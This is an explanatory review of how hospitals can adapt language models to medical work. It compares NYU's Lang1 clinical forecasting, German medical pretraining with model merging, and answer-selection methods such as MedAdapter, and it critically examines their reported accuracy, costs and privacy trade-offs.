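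Lang1 forecasts events such as death or readmission, while the DeFineMed models answer medical questions, so their scores are not comparable. But each project includes comparisons that help separate the effect of training on medical text from the effect of other training.

### How NYU trained and tested Lang1

Lang1 comes in three sizes, with 100 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. The group trained them on 627 billion tokens of web pages, books, code and articles, and on about 80 billion tokens of NYU's notes from 2003 to 2023, including pathology and radiology reports.

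Web text makes up 89% of this collection, but the training software drew equally from the web text and the notes. The 1-billion-parameter model, Lang1-1B, was trained on 314.5 billion tokens, which covered the notes about twice but only a quarter of the web text. Adding web text did little harm to the forecasts, and the group kept it to give the model some general knowledge.

For the test, which they call ReMedE, the researchers took 668,331 notes and asked five questions:

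- Will the patient be back in hospital within 30 days of discharge?
- Will the patient die during this stay?
- Will the stay last up to two days, three days, four to five days, or longer?
- Will the insurer reject the claim, even if it later pays on appeal?
- How high is the patient's Charlson comorbidity index, a standard score for the burden of chronic disease?

Hospital records contain the answers, so nobody had to label notes by hand. The number of training notes ranged from about 42,000 for predicting insurance to 362,000 for predicting readmission. The test notes date from 2024, later than all of Lang1's training data. This resembles real use, where a model trained on past patients predicts outcomes for new ones.

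The group scored the forecasts by AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks patients by risk. Suppose a model rates two patients who came back to hospital at 70% and 30%, and three who did not at 50%, 20% and 10%. That makes six pairs of one patient who came back and one who did not. The model ranks five pairs correctly and gets one wrong (30% against 50%), so

$$\text{AUROC}=\frac{5}{6}=83\%$$

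Halving all five risks would leave the AUROC unchanged, because it depends only on their order. A model with a high AUROC can also raise many false alarms when the event is rare. At NYU in 2024, about 18 in 1,000 patients died in hospital. At one alarm threshold, a model with an AUROC of 96% might flag 14 of the 18 patients who died but also 49 of the 982 who survived, so more than three quarters of its alarms would be false.

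### Forecasts with and without fine-tuning

The group first tested models zero-shot (with no training on the five tasks), including GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and the much larger DeepSeek-R1. The best AUROC for death in hospital was 94.2%, but scores on the other four tasks ranged from 36.6% to 71.7%. A score below 50% means the model ranked more pairs wrongly than correctly.

An admission note often shows that a patient is close to death, but whether an insurer will reject a claim depends on rules and paperwork that the note may not mention. The group suspects that web text rarely covers these either. The test may also have underrated GPT-4o. Its probabilities were not available, so the researchers asked it each question ten times and counted the answers, which gave many patients the same score.

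Eric Oermann, the senior author of the NYU study in which general-purpose models beat clinical AI tools, also supervised Lang1. The two findings are compatible because answering a doctor's question takes medical knowledge, while Lang1's forecasts also depend on how the particular health system works.

Fine-tuning changed the results greatly. The table compares Lang1-1B with Llama 3.2 1B, a general-purpose model of about the same size, after both were fine-tuned separately for each task.

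| Task | Lang1-1B before | Lang1-1B after | Llama 3.2 1B after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission | 48% | 77% | 72% |
| Death in hospital | 56% | 96% | 95% |
| Length of stay | 55% | 77% | 73% |
| Chronic disease | 54% | 90% | 88% |
| Insurance denial | 43% | 87% | 85% |

After fine-tuning, Lang1-1B beat the best zero-shot score on every task, by 1.7 points for predicting death and 23.7 points for predicting insurance denial. *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* also reports leads of 3.6 to 6.8 points over two fine-tuned general-purpose models, Llama 3.2 1B and a 70-billion-parameter Llama. But in the table, which uses figures from the same paper, the lead over Llama 3.2 1B is only one to five points.

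The setup of the comparison with the 70-billion-parameter model favours Lang1, because the group trained every weight in the small models but had to use LoRA on the large one to fit it into memory. The group also cut the notes to 512 tokens for fine-tuning, which is roughly the first 380 words of discharge notes that average about 1,000. A large model might have made better use of the rest. The result shows that a small model can do these jobs well, but not that a large one would do worse with equally thorough training.

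A single Lang1-1B model can also handle all five tasks. When the group fine-tuned it on all of them together, no score fell by more than about a point. Llama 3.2 1B did much worse with the same training, and its AUROC for predicting death dropped from 95% to 79%. Fine-tuning on one task sometimes worsened performance on the others. After Lang1-1B was fine-tuned only on insurance denials, its AUROC for predicting death was 30%, so a hospital should not reuse a model for a new forecast without testing it.

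### What the clinical notes added

For readmission, the group also fine-tuned a copy of Lang1-1B that started from random weights, without pretraining. This makes it possible to estimate how much pretraining and fine-tuning each contributed.

| Training before fine-tuning | AUROC for readmission |
|---|---|
| None | About 70% |
| 9 trillion tokens of general text (Llama 3.2 1B) | 72% |
| 314.5 billion tokens, half of them clinical (Lang1-1B) | 77% |

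Guessing gives 50%, so fine-tuning alone accounts for about 20 of Lang1-1B's 27 points above chance. General pretraining adds about two points, and clinical pretraining about five more. This split is approximate because Llama and Lang1 differ in design as well as training text. The split also comes from a task with 362,000 labelled notes, enough for a model to learn a lot without pretraining.

Without fine-tuning, pretraining on more text improved Lang1's reading comprehension, but its forecasts stayed at or below chance. According to the group, this is because predicting the next word of a note doesn't teach a model what happened to the patient afterwards.

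Clinical pretraining helped much more when labels were scarce. The evidence comes from MIMIC-III, intensive care records from Beth Israel hospital in Boston. The group fine-tuned each model on either New York or Boston notes, then tested them all on Boston patients.

| Model | Fine-tuned on notes from | Readmission | Death | Length of stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lang1-1B | New York | 66.4% | 83.7% | 65.2% |
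| Lang1-1B | Boston | 67.7% | 85.5% | 64.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | New York | 60.8% | 83.1% | 61.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Boston | 58.3% | 77.3% | 55.2% |

Only about 4,500 Boston notes were available for training models to predict death and length of stay. With these, Lang1-1B beat Llama by eight points on death and almost ten on length of stay. With New York's 335,000 notes, its lead shrank to less than one point on death and under four on length of stay. Hospitals with few labelled notes would therefore gain most from clinical pretraining, but they are also the least able to pay for it.

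The table is also good evidence that Lang1 works outside NYU. In Boston, the version fine-tuned in New York did about as well as the version fine-tuned locally. Both scored far lower than Lang1-1B did at NYU, but probably because of the patients rather than the change of city. Everyone in intensive care is very ill, so it is harder to tell who will die. But both hospitals are academic centres in large north-eastern cities, and a rural clinic's notes could differ from NYU's much more than Boston's do.

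### Language models against conventional machine learning

A hospital might also get its forecasts from a newer general-purpose model without fine-tuning, or from conventional machine learning without a language model. In 2023, *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* found that clinical models with 345 million parameters, fine-tuned on limited data, substantially outperformed much larger models given only a prompt and a few examples.

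Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *ClinicRealm*, found that newer models had reversed this. They compared 15 large language models with five older, smaller ones of the BERT type, which usually classify text rather than write it, and 11 conventional models. The conventional models use structured records, which hold numbers such as blood pressure and laboratory results. The patients came from the same Boston hospital. Some of the AUROCs were:

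| Forecast | Language model without fine-tuning | Model trained on 8,750 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Death, from first-day notes | DeepSeek-R1, 90.8% | GatorTron (BERT type), 88.0% |
| Death, from structured records | GPT-4o with examples in the prompt, 86.0% | AdaCare (conventional), 94.3% |
| Readmission, from structured records | GPT-5, 65.7% | LSTM (conventional), 82.5% |

Conventional models trained on thousands of past patients did much better than language models on structured records. When the group trained AdaCare on only ten patients, its AUROC for predicting death fell to 80.0%, below GPT-4o's. Language models may therefore help with a new disease, before a hospital has seen many cases. But this depends on the data, since another conventional model reached 99.4% after training on ten Covid patients from Tongji Hospital in China.

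Zhu and colleagues overstate their result when they write that the leading language models "decisively outperform" BERT models on notes. The test set had 200 patients, 20 of whom died. Moving just one of those 20 from the top of a model's ranking to the bottom would lower its AUROC by five points, which is more than DeepSeek-R1's lead over GatorTron. The large models also received up to 8,192 tokens of input, while the BERT models received at most 512. GatorTron did have one advantage, because its pretraining included notes from the same database.

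Medical versions of large language models showed no clear advantage over general-purpose ones, and several followed instructions too poorly to be scored. Adding more data to the prompt could also worsen results. GPT-5's AUROC for identifying patients who had died was 97.6% with discharge summaries alone and 92.0% when the prompt also included structured records. Doctors write these summaries after the outcome, so neither figure measures how well GPT-5 forecasts death.

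On readmission, the study seems to contradict NYU's. OpenAI's o3-mini reached 87.6% from discharge summaries without fine-tuning, while no zero-shot model at NYU scored above 71.7% on that task. But Zhu and colleagues also counted a death within 30 days of discharge as a readmission, and such a death is easy to foresee when the summary says the patient is going to a hospice. Readmission or death also occurred in 53 of their 200 test patients (26.5%), compared with a rate of 11% at NYU. Models with and without fine-tuning would have to be tested on the same patients to settle whether fine-tuning is still worth the effort.

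Fine-tuning also left Lang1 well calibrated, a benefit that the AUROC does not measure. Of the patients it gives a 20% risk, about 20% go on to have the event. The best language models in *ClinicRealm* ranked patients well but apparently rated far too many as high-risk. Clinicians reviewed 100 of their forecasts, chosen at random, and found 60 false alarms and only one missed event. A ward deciding whom to call back needs calibrated risks, or at least a threshold based on its own past patients.

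### DeFineMed: finding medical German on the web

Doll and colleagues started from the German part of FineWeb2, a public collection of web text with 428 million German documents. Sorting them all with a large language model would have been slow and expensive, so the group used one to train a cheaper sorter:

1. Mixtral 8x7B, an open-weight model, read about 260,000 documents and answered whether each was both medical and of high quality. It accepted 49,000. Three people checked 100 of its decisions and agreed with about 91%.
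2. The group fine-tuned a classifier with 279 million parameters to reproduce Mixtral's answers. On documents held back for testing, it found 80% of those that Mixtral had accepted, and 95% of its own selections were correct.
3. The classifier went through the whole collection in about 400 processor hours and kept 7.3 million documents, with 5.1 billion words.

The final collection may be less medical than these figures suggest. Mixtral accepted 19% of its sample, but the classifier kept only 1.7% of all the documents, and the group does not explain the difference. When medical pages are rarer, a larger share of the classifier's selections will be mistakes. In the test, it wrongly accepted about 1% of the non-medical documents. At that rate, it would wrongly accept about 4 million documents across the whole set, more than half the number it kept. Many of these might still be close to medicine,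 such as a page on whether tilapia is a dirty fish, which Mixtral accepted.

The group then continued pretraining Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and Mistral Small, which has 24 billion parameters, making two passes over the medical text with each. Training Qwen took 64 processors 64 hours, or 4,096 processor hours. At $2 per processor hour, that training and the filtering together would cost about $9,000, a tenth of the cost of training Lang1-1B at the same rate.

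### Merging the adapted model with the original

All three models had already learned to follow instructions, and they lost some of that ability during the continued pretraining. To restore it, the group merged each adapted model with its original by spherical linear interpolation, or SLERP. Take the same block of weights from both versions and write it as two long lists of numbers, $u$ from the original and $v$ from the adapted model. If $\theta$ is the angle between them, the merged block is

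$$\text{slerp}(u,v;t)=\frac{\sin((1-t)\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,u+\frac{\sin(t\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,v,\qquad \cos\theta=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Setting $t=0$ gives the original weights, and $t=1$ gives the adapted ones. With $u=(1,0)$, $v=(0,1)$ and $t=\tfrac12$, the result is $(0.71,\,0.71)$, which has length 1, like $u$ and $v$. An ordinary average would be $(0.5,\,0.5)$, with a length of only 0.71. SLERP avoids this shrinkage by moving along an arc instead of a straight line. However, the weights of two versions of one model usually point in nearly the same direction, in which case the result is close to an ordinary average.

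The group varied $t$ from layer to layer. In the first layer, the part that relates tokens to one another came from the original model and most of the rest came from the adapted one. The last layer reversed this, and the layers in between mixed the two models. Merging requires no further training, so even a small team could try several settings.

### How much of the gap closed

The main question was whether an adapted 7-billion-parameter model could compete with an unadapted one three times its size. The tests were three sets of German medical questions and MedQA-de, a machine translation of 500 MedQA questions. The share of the gap that closed on average is

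$$\frac{65.28-59.08}{71.94-59.08}=48\%$$

| Test | Qwen 7B, original | Qwen 7B, adapted and merged | Mistral Small 24B, original | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomy | 54.1% | 65.2% | 66.7% | 88% |
| Clinical knowledge | 69.1% | 75.9% | 78.9% | 69% |
| College medicine | 63.0% | 65.9% | 73.4% | 28% |
| MedQA-de | 50.2% | 54.2% | 68.8% | 22% |
| Average | 59.1% | 65.3% | 71.9% | 48% |

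The average gives 135 anatomy questions the same weight as the 500 in MedQA-de. If every question counts equally, adaptation closed 38% of the gap. On MedQA-de, the adapted model got only 20 more questions right, which could be chance. MedQA-de's exam questions describe patients and take several steps to answer, so the larger model's advantage on them probably matters more to a doctor than its small lead in anatomy.

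The 24-billion-parameter model also improved with adaptation, from 71.9% to 74.9%, which put it 9.7 points ahead of the adapted Qwen model. A hospital that can run either model still loses a lot of performance by choosing the smaller one.

Much of Qwen's gain came from training on more German text, whatever the subject. As a control, the group trained another copy on the same amount of randomly chosen German web text, less than 1% of which was medical. After merging, this copy averaged 62.9%. Ordinary German text therefore produced 3.9 points of the 6.2-point gain, and choosing medical text added the other 2.3. Before merging, these contributions were 2.6 and 3.2 points. On MedQA-de, the copy trained on random text scored 54.4%, slightly better than the medical copy.

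Doll and colleagues describe the medical version as clearly better on average, but each average has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so its 2.3-point lead is not firm evidence. The method may help English-speaking hospitals less, because general-purpose models have already trained on so much English. It could help more in languages less common online than German, if enough medical text can be found.

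### Better answers, with side effects

To compare longer answers, the group had GPT-4.1 mini judge pairs of replies to translated medical questions. The adapted Qwen model won 66% of its comparisons with the original. Adaptation also raised Qwen's win rate against the unadapted Mistral Small from 9% to 31%. The group emphasises this roughly 3.5-fold increase, but the adapted model still lost about two in three comparisons with Mistral.

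Some of the gain may come from longer answers, since adaptation made the 7-billion-parameter models wordier and the judge was instructed to reward completeness. The adapted Mistral Small lost to the original model in these comparisons, although it had improved on the exam questions. The group suspects that its merging settings did not suit a model of that size.

GPT-4.1 also checked 216 answers from each model for faults. Invented facts, omissions, contradictions and overconfidence became less common in both smaller models. But after adaptation, Mistral 7B mixed languages in 207 of its 216 answers, up from 12 before, while Qwen showed no such rise. Answers with spelling mistakes rose from 85 to 125 for Mistral 7B and fell from 118 to 41 for Qwen. The same adaptation method can therefore improve one model and make another almost unusable. The exam scores did not reveal the problem, since Mistral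 7B's average rose by nearly seven points.

No clinicians judged the answers, and none of the tests used German patients' notes. The original models date from 2024 and early 2025, so a newer general-purpose model of the same size may already outperform the adapted ones, as happened with several medical models on Medmarks.

### What a small hospital could copy or borrow

A 40-bed hospital can copy Lang1's fine-tuning, which produced most of the performance gains, but not its pretraining. Full fine-tuning of a 1-billion-parameter model needs about 16 gigabytes of memory, plus more for activations, so one good processor is enough.

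The number of events is a tighter limit. If 70% of the beds are full and patients stay four days on average, the hospital admits about 2,600 people a year. At NYU's rates, about 290 would be readmitted within 30 days and 45 would die in hospital. The Boston training notes included about 480 deaths, and this hospital would take over ten years to record that many. Readmission is therefore a more realistic first task. If the hospital has good structured records, it should try conventional models first, since they need little computing power to train and did best in *ClinicRealm* when they had enough data.

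For answering questions in German, the cheapest step is to run a larger, compressed model. At 4 bits, Mistral Small needs about as much memory as an uncompressed Qwen2.5 7B. It would be slower, but even unadapted it would probably beat the adapted Qwen model, because 4-bit compression lowered scores so little on Medmarks. It makes more sense for a national institute or university to filter the web and continue the pretraining, since it could do this once for all the hospitals that use the language.

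Such a model is also easier to share, because it contains no hospital records. NYU trained Lang1 on essentially unaltered clinical notes, so its weights could reveal patients' details, as privacy researchers have found with similar models. According to the Lang1 paper, NYU plans to release the code and a service for testing outside models on ReMedE, but not the weights.

NYU Langone's *Consortium for Operational Medical AI* does share an older model, NYUTron. It is a BERT-type model that was trained on 7.25 million notes and makes the same five kinds of forecast. *Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines*, the 2023 paper that introduced NYUTron, reported AUROCs at NYU of 78.7% to 94.9%, which were 5 to 15 points higher than those of traditional models. Both NYUTron and Lang1-1B became less accurate at forecasting readmission as the test notes got newer, so an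 institution that uses NYUTron should plan to fine-tune it on its own recent notes.

A model trained on the structured records of 2.57 million Stanford patients is publicly accessible. *A multi-center study on the adaptability of a shared foundation model* tested it on eight prediction tasks, using data from a children's hospital in Toronto and from Boston. The study also tested versions with continued pretraining on local records. A small hospital can cheaply check any of these models on last year's patients before relying on it.

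## Choosing among a model's answers: MedAdapter

A hospital that can't pretrain or fine-tune a large model can still choose among the model's answers. In 2024 Shi and colleagues at Georgia Tech and Emory University proposed MedAdapter, in which the large model answers each question eight times and a small second model picks one answer.

GPT-5 and its successors have since replaced the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models used in that study, and open-weight families such as Qwen3 have replaced LLaMA 2. The best closed models get about 99% of MedQA questions right, which leaves a scorer almost nothing to correct on that exam. The method is more relevant to the small models that a hospital can run itself, and researchers were still testing versions of it in 2026.

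### How the small model learns to score

Training and use take four steps:

1. The large model answers every training question eight times and writes out its reasoning each time.
2. Software compares each final answer with the known one and labels it right ($z=1$) or wrong ($z=0$).
3. A small model called Longformer, with 110 million parameters, reads the question, the reasoning and the answer together. It learns to output a score $V$ between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the answer is right.
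4. When a new question comes in, the large model again writes eight answers, and the software returns the one with the highest score.

Labelling requires only the correct final answers, so nobody has to mark the reasoning. With eight answers each, MedQA's 10,178 training questions produce about 81,000 labelled examples. The paper attributes the eight answers to "greedy decoding", which always takes the most probable token and would give the same answer eight times. The answers printed in the paper differ, so the researchers must have used some random sampling.

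The small model learns by minimising the cross-entropy loss:

$$L=-\big[z\log V+(1-z)\log(1-V)\big]$$

A right answer with a score of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, and one with a score of 0.2 adds 1.61. The paper prints this formula without its minus sign, presumably by mistake, since minimising that version would train the small model to give right answers low scores.

Suppose a model gets the exam question about the woman with Graves' disease, and the small model scores its eight answers as follows (the scores are invented):

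| Answer | Times given | Scores | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSH receptor (correct) | 3 | 0.91, 0.72, 0.66 | 2.29 |
| Acetylcholine receptor | 4 | 0.48, 0.35, 0.30, 0.22 | 1.35 |
| Double-stranded DNA | 1 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

A majority vote wrongly picks the acetylcholine receptor, while MedAdapter returns the answer that scored 0.91, which is correct. Weighted voting, which adds up the scores for each option, also gives the correct answer here.

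In one example from the paper, MedAdapter selected a correct answer that came with faulty reasoning. The question is about testing sensation in the arm, and the correct option is B, that the sense of position travels along the same nerve tracts as light touch. The large model chose D four times, A three times and B once. The single B had the highest score, 0.896, so MedAdapter selected it, while a vote would have selected D, the most common answer. But the reasoning before that B put position sense and light touch in different tracts, which contradicts the answer and would mislead a doctor who read it. The training labels depend only on the final letter, so training can reward bad reasoning that ends in the correct letter.

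### Results on three models

Shi and colleagues used eight tests. Besides exam questions, they included yes-or-no questions about research papers (BioASQ), the same with "maybe" as a third option (PubMedQA), health claims to fact-check (PubHealth), and MedNLI, which asks whether a statement follows from a sentence based on a patient's notes. These are some of the accuracies:

| Model | Test | One answer | Majority vote | MedAdapter | Fine-tuning |
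|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | MedQA | 61.5% | 67.7% | 68.7% | 63.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | PubMedQA | 56.0% | 71.6% | 73.4% | 71.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | BioASQ | 84.7% | 87.9% | 93.6% | 95.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | MedNLI | 66.6% | 69.2% | 75.1% | 91.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | PubHealth | 23.4% | 25.4% | 33.4% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4 | MedQA | 83.9% | 84.1% | 84.1% | Not tested |
| GPT-4 | PubMedQA | 69.2% | 72.2% | 77.4% | Not tested |
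| LLaMA-2-7B | MedQA | 16.4% | 22.4% | 32.5% | 33.4% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | BioASQ | 16.1% | 17.7% | 62.9% | 63.3% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | MedNLI | 17.8% | 27.9% | 30.5% | 65.5% |

MedAdapter raised GPT-3.5's accuracy by an average of 9.7 points across the eight tests. The abstract gives 10.96, apparently because the text lists the gain on PubHealth as 20.05 points when the table shows 10.05.

The paper also reports an average gain of 11.3 points from MedAdapter and 10.1 from fine-tuning GPT-3.5. Those averages leave out three of the eight tests, and fine-tuning did better on all three. Across all eight, fine-tuning gained 12.1 points and MedAdapter 9.7. Fine-tuning's largest lead was on MedNLI, the test closest to a hospital's own records. Using both gave the best result on every test, so a group that can fine-tune might still add a scorer.

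GPT-4 gained much less, 3.3 points on average. On MedQA its accuracy rose from 83.90% to 84.13%, or three more correct answers out of 1,273. MedAdapter may have corrected three answers and made none wrong, or corrected 40 and made 37 wrong. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026), a study of mathematics questions, counts these two kinds of change separately, as "rescues" and "regressions". A hospital testing a scorer should do the same, because a method that makes 37 correct answers wrong needs much closer supervision.

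### How much a plain vote achieves

Majority voting alone, which a clinic could set up in an afternoon, raised GPT-3.5's accuracy by an average of 5.9 points, about 60% of MedAdapter's gain. On MedQA, it raised accuracy by 6.2 points, compared with MedAdapter's 7.2.

Voting helps only when the right answer is the model's most frequent one. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time and otherwise gives the same wrong answer. A majority vote over nine attempts will be right 73% of the time. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the vote will be right 27% of the time with nine attempts and about 5% with 65. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found this effect in small models, where voting lowered accuracy on most of the hard science questions.

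A scorer can do better because it needs only one right answer to choose from. If each attempt has a probability $p$ of being right, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $K$ attempts is right is

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

With $p=40\%$ and nine attempts, the chance that at least one answer is correct is 99%. Only a perfect scorer would reach that accuracy. If the model gives the same wrong answer every time, $p$ is zero and neither method can help.

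Voting also requires answers that match, so it can't choose among eight discharge letters, though a scorer can, at least in principle. Shi and colleagues tried MedAdapter with GPT-3.5 on open medical questions and on summaries of Covid research. Word overlap with the reference texts rose slightly, from 0.237 to 0.246 on the questions and from 0.167 to 0.182 on the summaries. These changes are too small, and word overlap too crude, to show that the answers became safer.

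### Scores worse than guessing

LLaMA-2-7B started below chance on all eight tests. On BioASQ, it got 16.1% of the questions right, while guessing yes or no at random would get about half. The most likely explanation is that most of its replies contained no answer that the marking software could read. The paper does not state how such replies were scored.

If unreadable replies counted as wrong and readable ones were right half the time, then about 32% of the replies were readable. The chance of at least one readable reply in eight independent attempts would be $1-0.68^8$, or 95%. A scorer that had learned only to pick a readable reply would then get about 48% of the questions right with no medical knowledge. That would account for 32 of the 47 points that MedAdapter gained on this test. The vote's gain of less than two points fits this explanation if unreadable replies were counted in the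 vote, because they would usually have won it.

LLaMA-3-8B scored 27.8% on MedQA in the MedAdapter study and 59.7% in the University of Calgary's study of models for emergency departments. The two groups may have used different versions of the model, but a gap of 32 points on the same exam suggests a problem with the prompt or the marking. MedAdapter raised the lower score only to 32.4%, and a clearer prompt might have raised it far more at no cost. The gap between LLaMA 3 and GPT-4 in 2024 was probably much smaller than MedAdapter's results suggest.

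Some of the prompts had other problems. The task in the MediQA-RQE test is to decide whether one medical question in a pair entails the other, but the prompt had models judge whether the second text correctly answered the first. Even GPT-4 scored 51%, about the same as guessing.

### What leaves the hospital, and what it costs

Adapting a closed model with MedAdapter sends the training questions to the company that runs the model, because the model has to answer them before its answers can be scored. Any patients' notes in the questions are sent too. The correct answers and the trained scorer stay in the hospital. Shi and colleagues' claim that the method shares no training data with outsiders is therefore only partly true.

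The group acknowledges that every later question also goes to the outside model, and that MedAdapter therefore can't handle identifiable patient information when used with a closed model. A hospital with a suitable contract could still send such questions lawfully. The privacy advantage over fine-tuning is then only that the company doesn't need to store a training file or host a model that may have memorised patients' records. If the hospital runs an open-weight model on its own computers, no data has to leave the hospital.

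For comparison, the group fine-tuned GPT-3.5 through Microsoft's Azure service, which they considered HIPAA-compliant, after opting out of Microsoft's human review of the data. They considered OpenAI's own fine-tuning service non-compliant, so they only estimated its price.

Training for the five question-answering tests cost about $56 with MedAdapter and $360 with fine-tuning on Azure. Answering all the test questions cost $17.70 with MedAdapter, $27.89 with the fine-tuned models and $2.29 with plain GPT-3.5, so choosing among eight answers cost nearly eight times as much as asking once. This increase matters more with today's reasoning models, which can write thousands of tokens per answer.

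As with LoRA, a hospital would pay more for labels than for computing. At $150 an hour and two minutes per question, one physician would cost about $2,500 to answer 494 questions, the size of BioASQ's training set. Fewer can be enough, since training the scorer on 40% to 60% of the questions produced a noticeable gain. Enlarging the scorer from 110 million to 2.7 billion parameters helped little or not at all.

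MedAdapter saves memory, but less than the training figures alone suggest. Training the scorer for LLaMA-2-7B took 11.60 GiB (a GiB is slightly more than a gigabyte), while full fine-tuning took 78.65 GiB. But the large model must also write the training answers, which takes 25.42 GiB, and running both models together takes 33.00 GiB. A hospital therefore needs a processor with at least 33 GiB of memory. LoRA took 54.76 GiB in this study, but with an unusually high rank of 1,024. A low-rank version with compressed weights would need far less.

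### Medical scorers in 2026

The newer medical scorers score the reasoning as well as the final answer, or retrieve evidence before scoring. The tests below all used open-weight models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, so they don't show whether a scorer helps a current frontier model.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, introduced Med-TIV. Wenqi Shi, MedAdapter's first author, is one of the group. Their scorer, built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, searches medical abstracts and textbooks while it checks an answer. The software discards the answers that the scorer judges wrong and lets the rest vote. With up to 32 answers to each MedQA question, the results were:

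| Model | One answer | Majority vote | Vote after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 61.0% | 66.4% | 75.3% |
| AlphaMed 7B | 71.0% | 74.2% | 75.7% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 73.2% | 75.3% | 76.0% |

The scorer improved accuracy over the vote by 8.9 points for the weakest model but only 0.7 for the strongest. All three models ended up at about the same accuracy, perhaps because a scorer built on a small model can't reliably judge the questions that remain. Without a scorer, DeepSeek-R1 scored 90.3% in the same comparison. A clinic that can lawfully rent a stronger model would gain much more from doing so than from adding a scorer to a weak one.

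MedAdapter's rule of taking the highest-scored answer did badly in a larger test. In *MedPRMBench*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a scorer on reasoning into which language models had inserted errors, and 86 Chinese physicians checked the labels. Three 8-billion-parameter models then answered each question in two exam sets 64 times. The highest-scored answer was less accurate than the majority vote in five of the six comparisons, by up to 5.7 points. Weighted voting beat the majority vote in all six, but only by 0.2 to 1.1 points, and only one gain was statistically significant.

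The more answers a scorer ranks, the more likely it is to give at least one wrong answer a misleadingly high score. Suppose this happens to one wrong answer in 50. The chance of at least one such mistake is then 6% with three wrong answers among eight, and 33% with 20 among 64. MedAdapter had fewer answers to choose from, and its scorer was trained on answers from the same large model, so these results do not contradict the gains that Shi and colleagues reported, but they do suggest that weighted voting is safer.

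The same study gives a reason not to rely on a scorer for safety. The scorer caught 97.5% of faulty steps when the error was a changed number, but 68.8% when a safety check was missing and 53.4% when a necessary earlier step was missing. A scorer of this kind is therefore weakest at catching omissions, which made up most of the potentially severe errors on NOHARM. GPT-5.4, prompted to do the same job without training, caught 79% of all faulty steps but also rejected about a quarter of the correct steps around them.

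### Using the scorer only during training

Scoring every answer makes each question slower and more expensive to answer. *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers* (Fan, Pu and colleagues, 2026) introduces PROSE, a method that uses a scorer to train the model instead. The model answers each question many times, the scorer rates every step of the reasoning, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The reward for an answer is the score of its weakest step, because easy steps could raise an average enough to mask a bad one. Replies without a readable answer get no reward, which directly addresses the problem that probably affected LLaMA 2.

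PROSE needs no correct answers for the questions it trains on. It raised Llama 3.1 8B's average over four medical test sets from 63.5% to 74.0%, and the trained model runs without a scorer. On the four-option version of MedQA it reached 75.6%, compared with 69.9% for GPT-3.5, so a model that fits on one good processor can now beat the closed model that MedAdapter was designed to improve. The model had trained on the test questions themselves, without their answers, but the gains also carried over to test sets it had not trained on. PROSE requires access to the model's weights, so it doesn't work with closed models.

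The group also trained the model to agree with its own majority vote, but this raised the average only to 67.1%. They traced the small gain to the multiple-choice format. On mathematics problems with free answers, a model's mistakes were scattered over many numbers, and training towards the majority helped. When the same problems had four options, different mistakes led to the same wrong option, and accuracy rose and then collapsed.

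### Less room for choice in frontier models

Frontier models' answers vary less, so a vote or a scorer has fewer different answers to choose from. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested GPT-5 five times on each of 1,037 questions from the US law school entrance exam. All five answers agreed on 93% of the questions, and voting raised accuracy from 97.3% to 99.0%. When the model got a question wrong, it typically chose the same wrong option all five times, which no selection method can correct. The exam isn't medical, but Kim and colleagues found similar overconfidence in older models on medical questions designed to mislead them.

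Weighting votes by a model's confidence, whether stated or measured, doesn't seem to help either. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) tested seven ways of doing this with eight models on five benchmarks, and none of the 280 combinations was significantly better than a plain majority vote. A separately trained scorer might do better because it adds information from labelled cases.

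### Adjusting a closed model word by word

MedAdapter can only choose among answers the large model has already written. If none of eight draft letters follows the hospital's format, the highest-scored one won't either. *Prada* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that can change the text as the model writes it.

The hospital picks a small open-weight model, keeps one copy as it is and fine-tunes another on its private records with LoRA. Before each word, all three models give every possible next token a raw score, called a logit. The hospital's computer then adds the difference between its two small models to the outside model's score:

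$$z = z_{\text{outside}} + (z_{\text{tuned}} - z_{\text{original}})$$

Suppose a hospital has banned the abbreviation "od" for a drug taken once a day, because staff can misread it, and wants "daily" instead. With invented scores, the next word might come out like this:

| Next word | Outside model | Small model, original | Small model, tuned | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| od | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
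| daily | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A token's probability is proportional to $e^z$. If these were the only two options, the probability of "daily" would rise from 27% to 82%.

The training records never leave the hospital, which is a stronger guarantee than MedAdapter's. But the patient's text still goes to the outside company, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, along with the words chosen so far. Fine-tuning the small models took less than 16 gigabytes of memory, but the method requires the outside model to return its token scores and to split text into the same tokens as the small model. Shi and colleagues had already rejected methods of this type for GPT-3.5 because its token probabilities were not available.

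The Prada experiments used open-weight models in place of closed ones and did not include a dedicated medical test. On MMLU, a broad exam that covers some medicine, the older Llama-13B improved from 43.6% to 64.6%, more than it gained from direct fine-tuning. The newer Qwen2.5-7B scored 73.9% by itself, 74.5% with one small model and 72.8% with another. The main results omit the tuned small model's score on its own, so it is hard to tell how much the outside model contributed. On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B also slowed from 58 milliseconds per token by itself to between 131 and 206 with the small models on a portable device.

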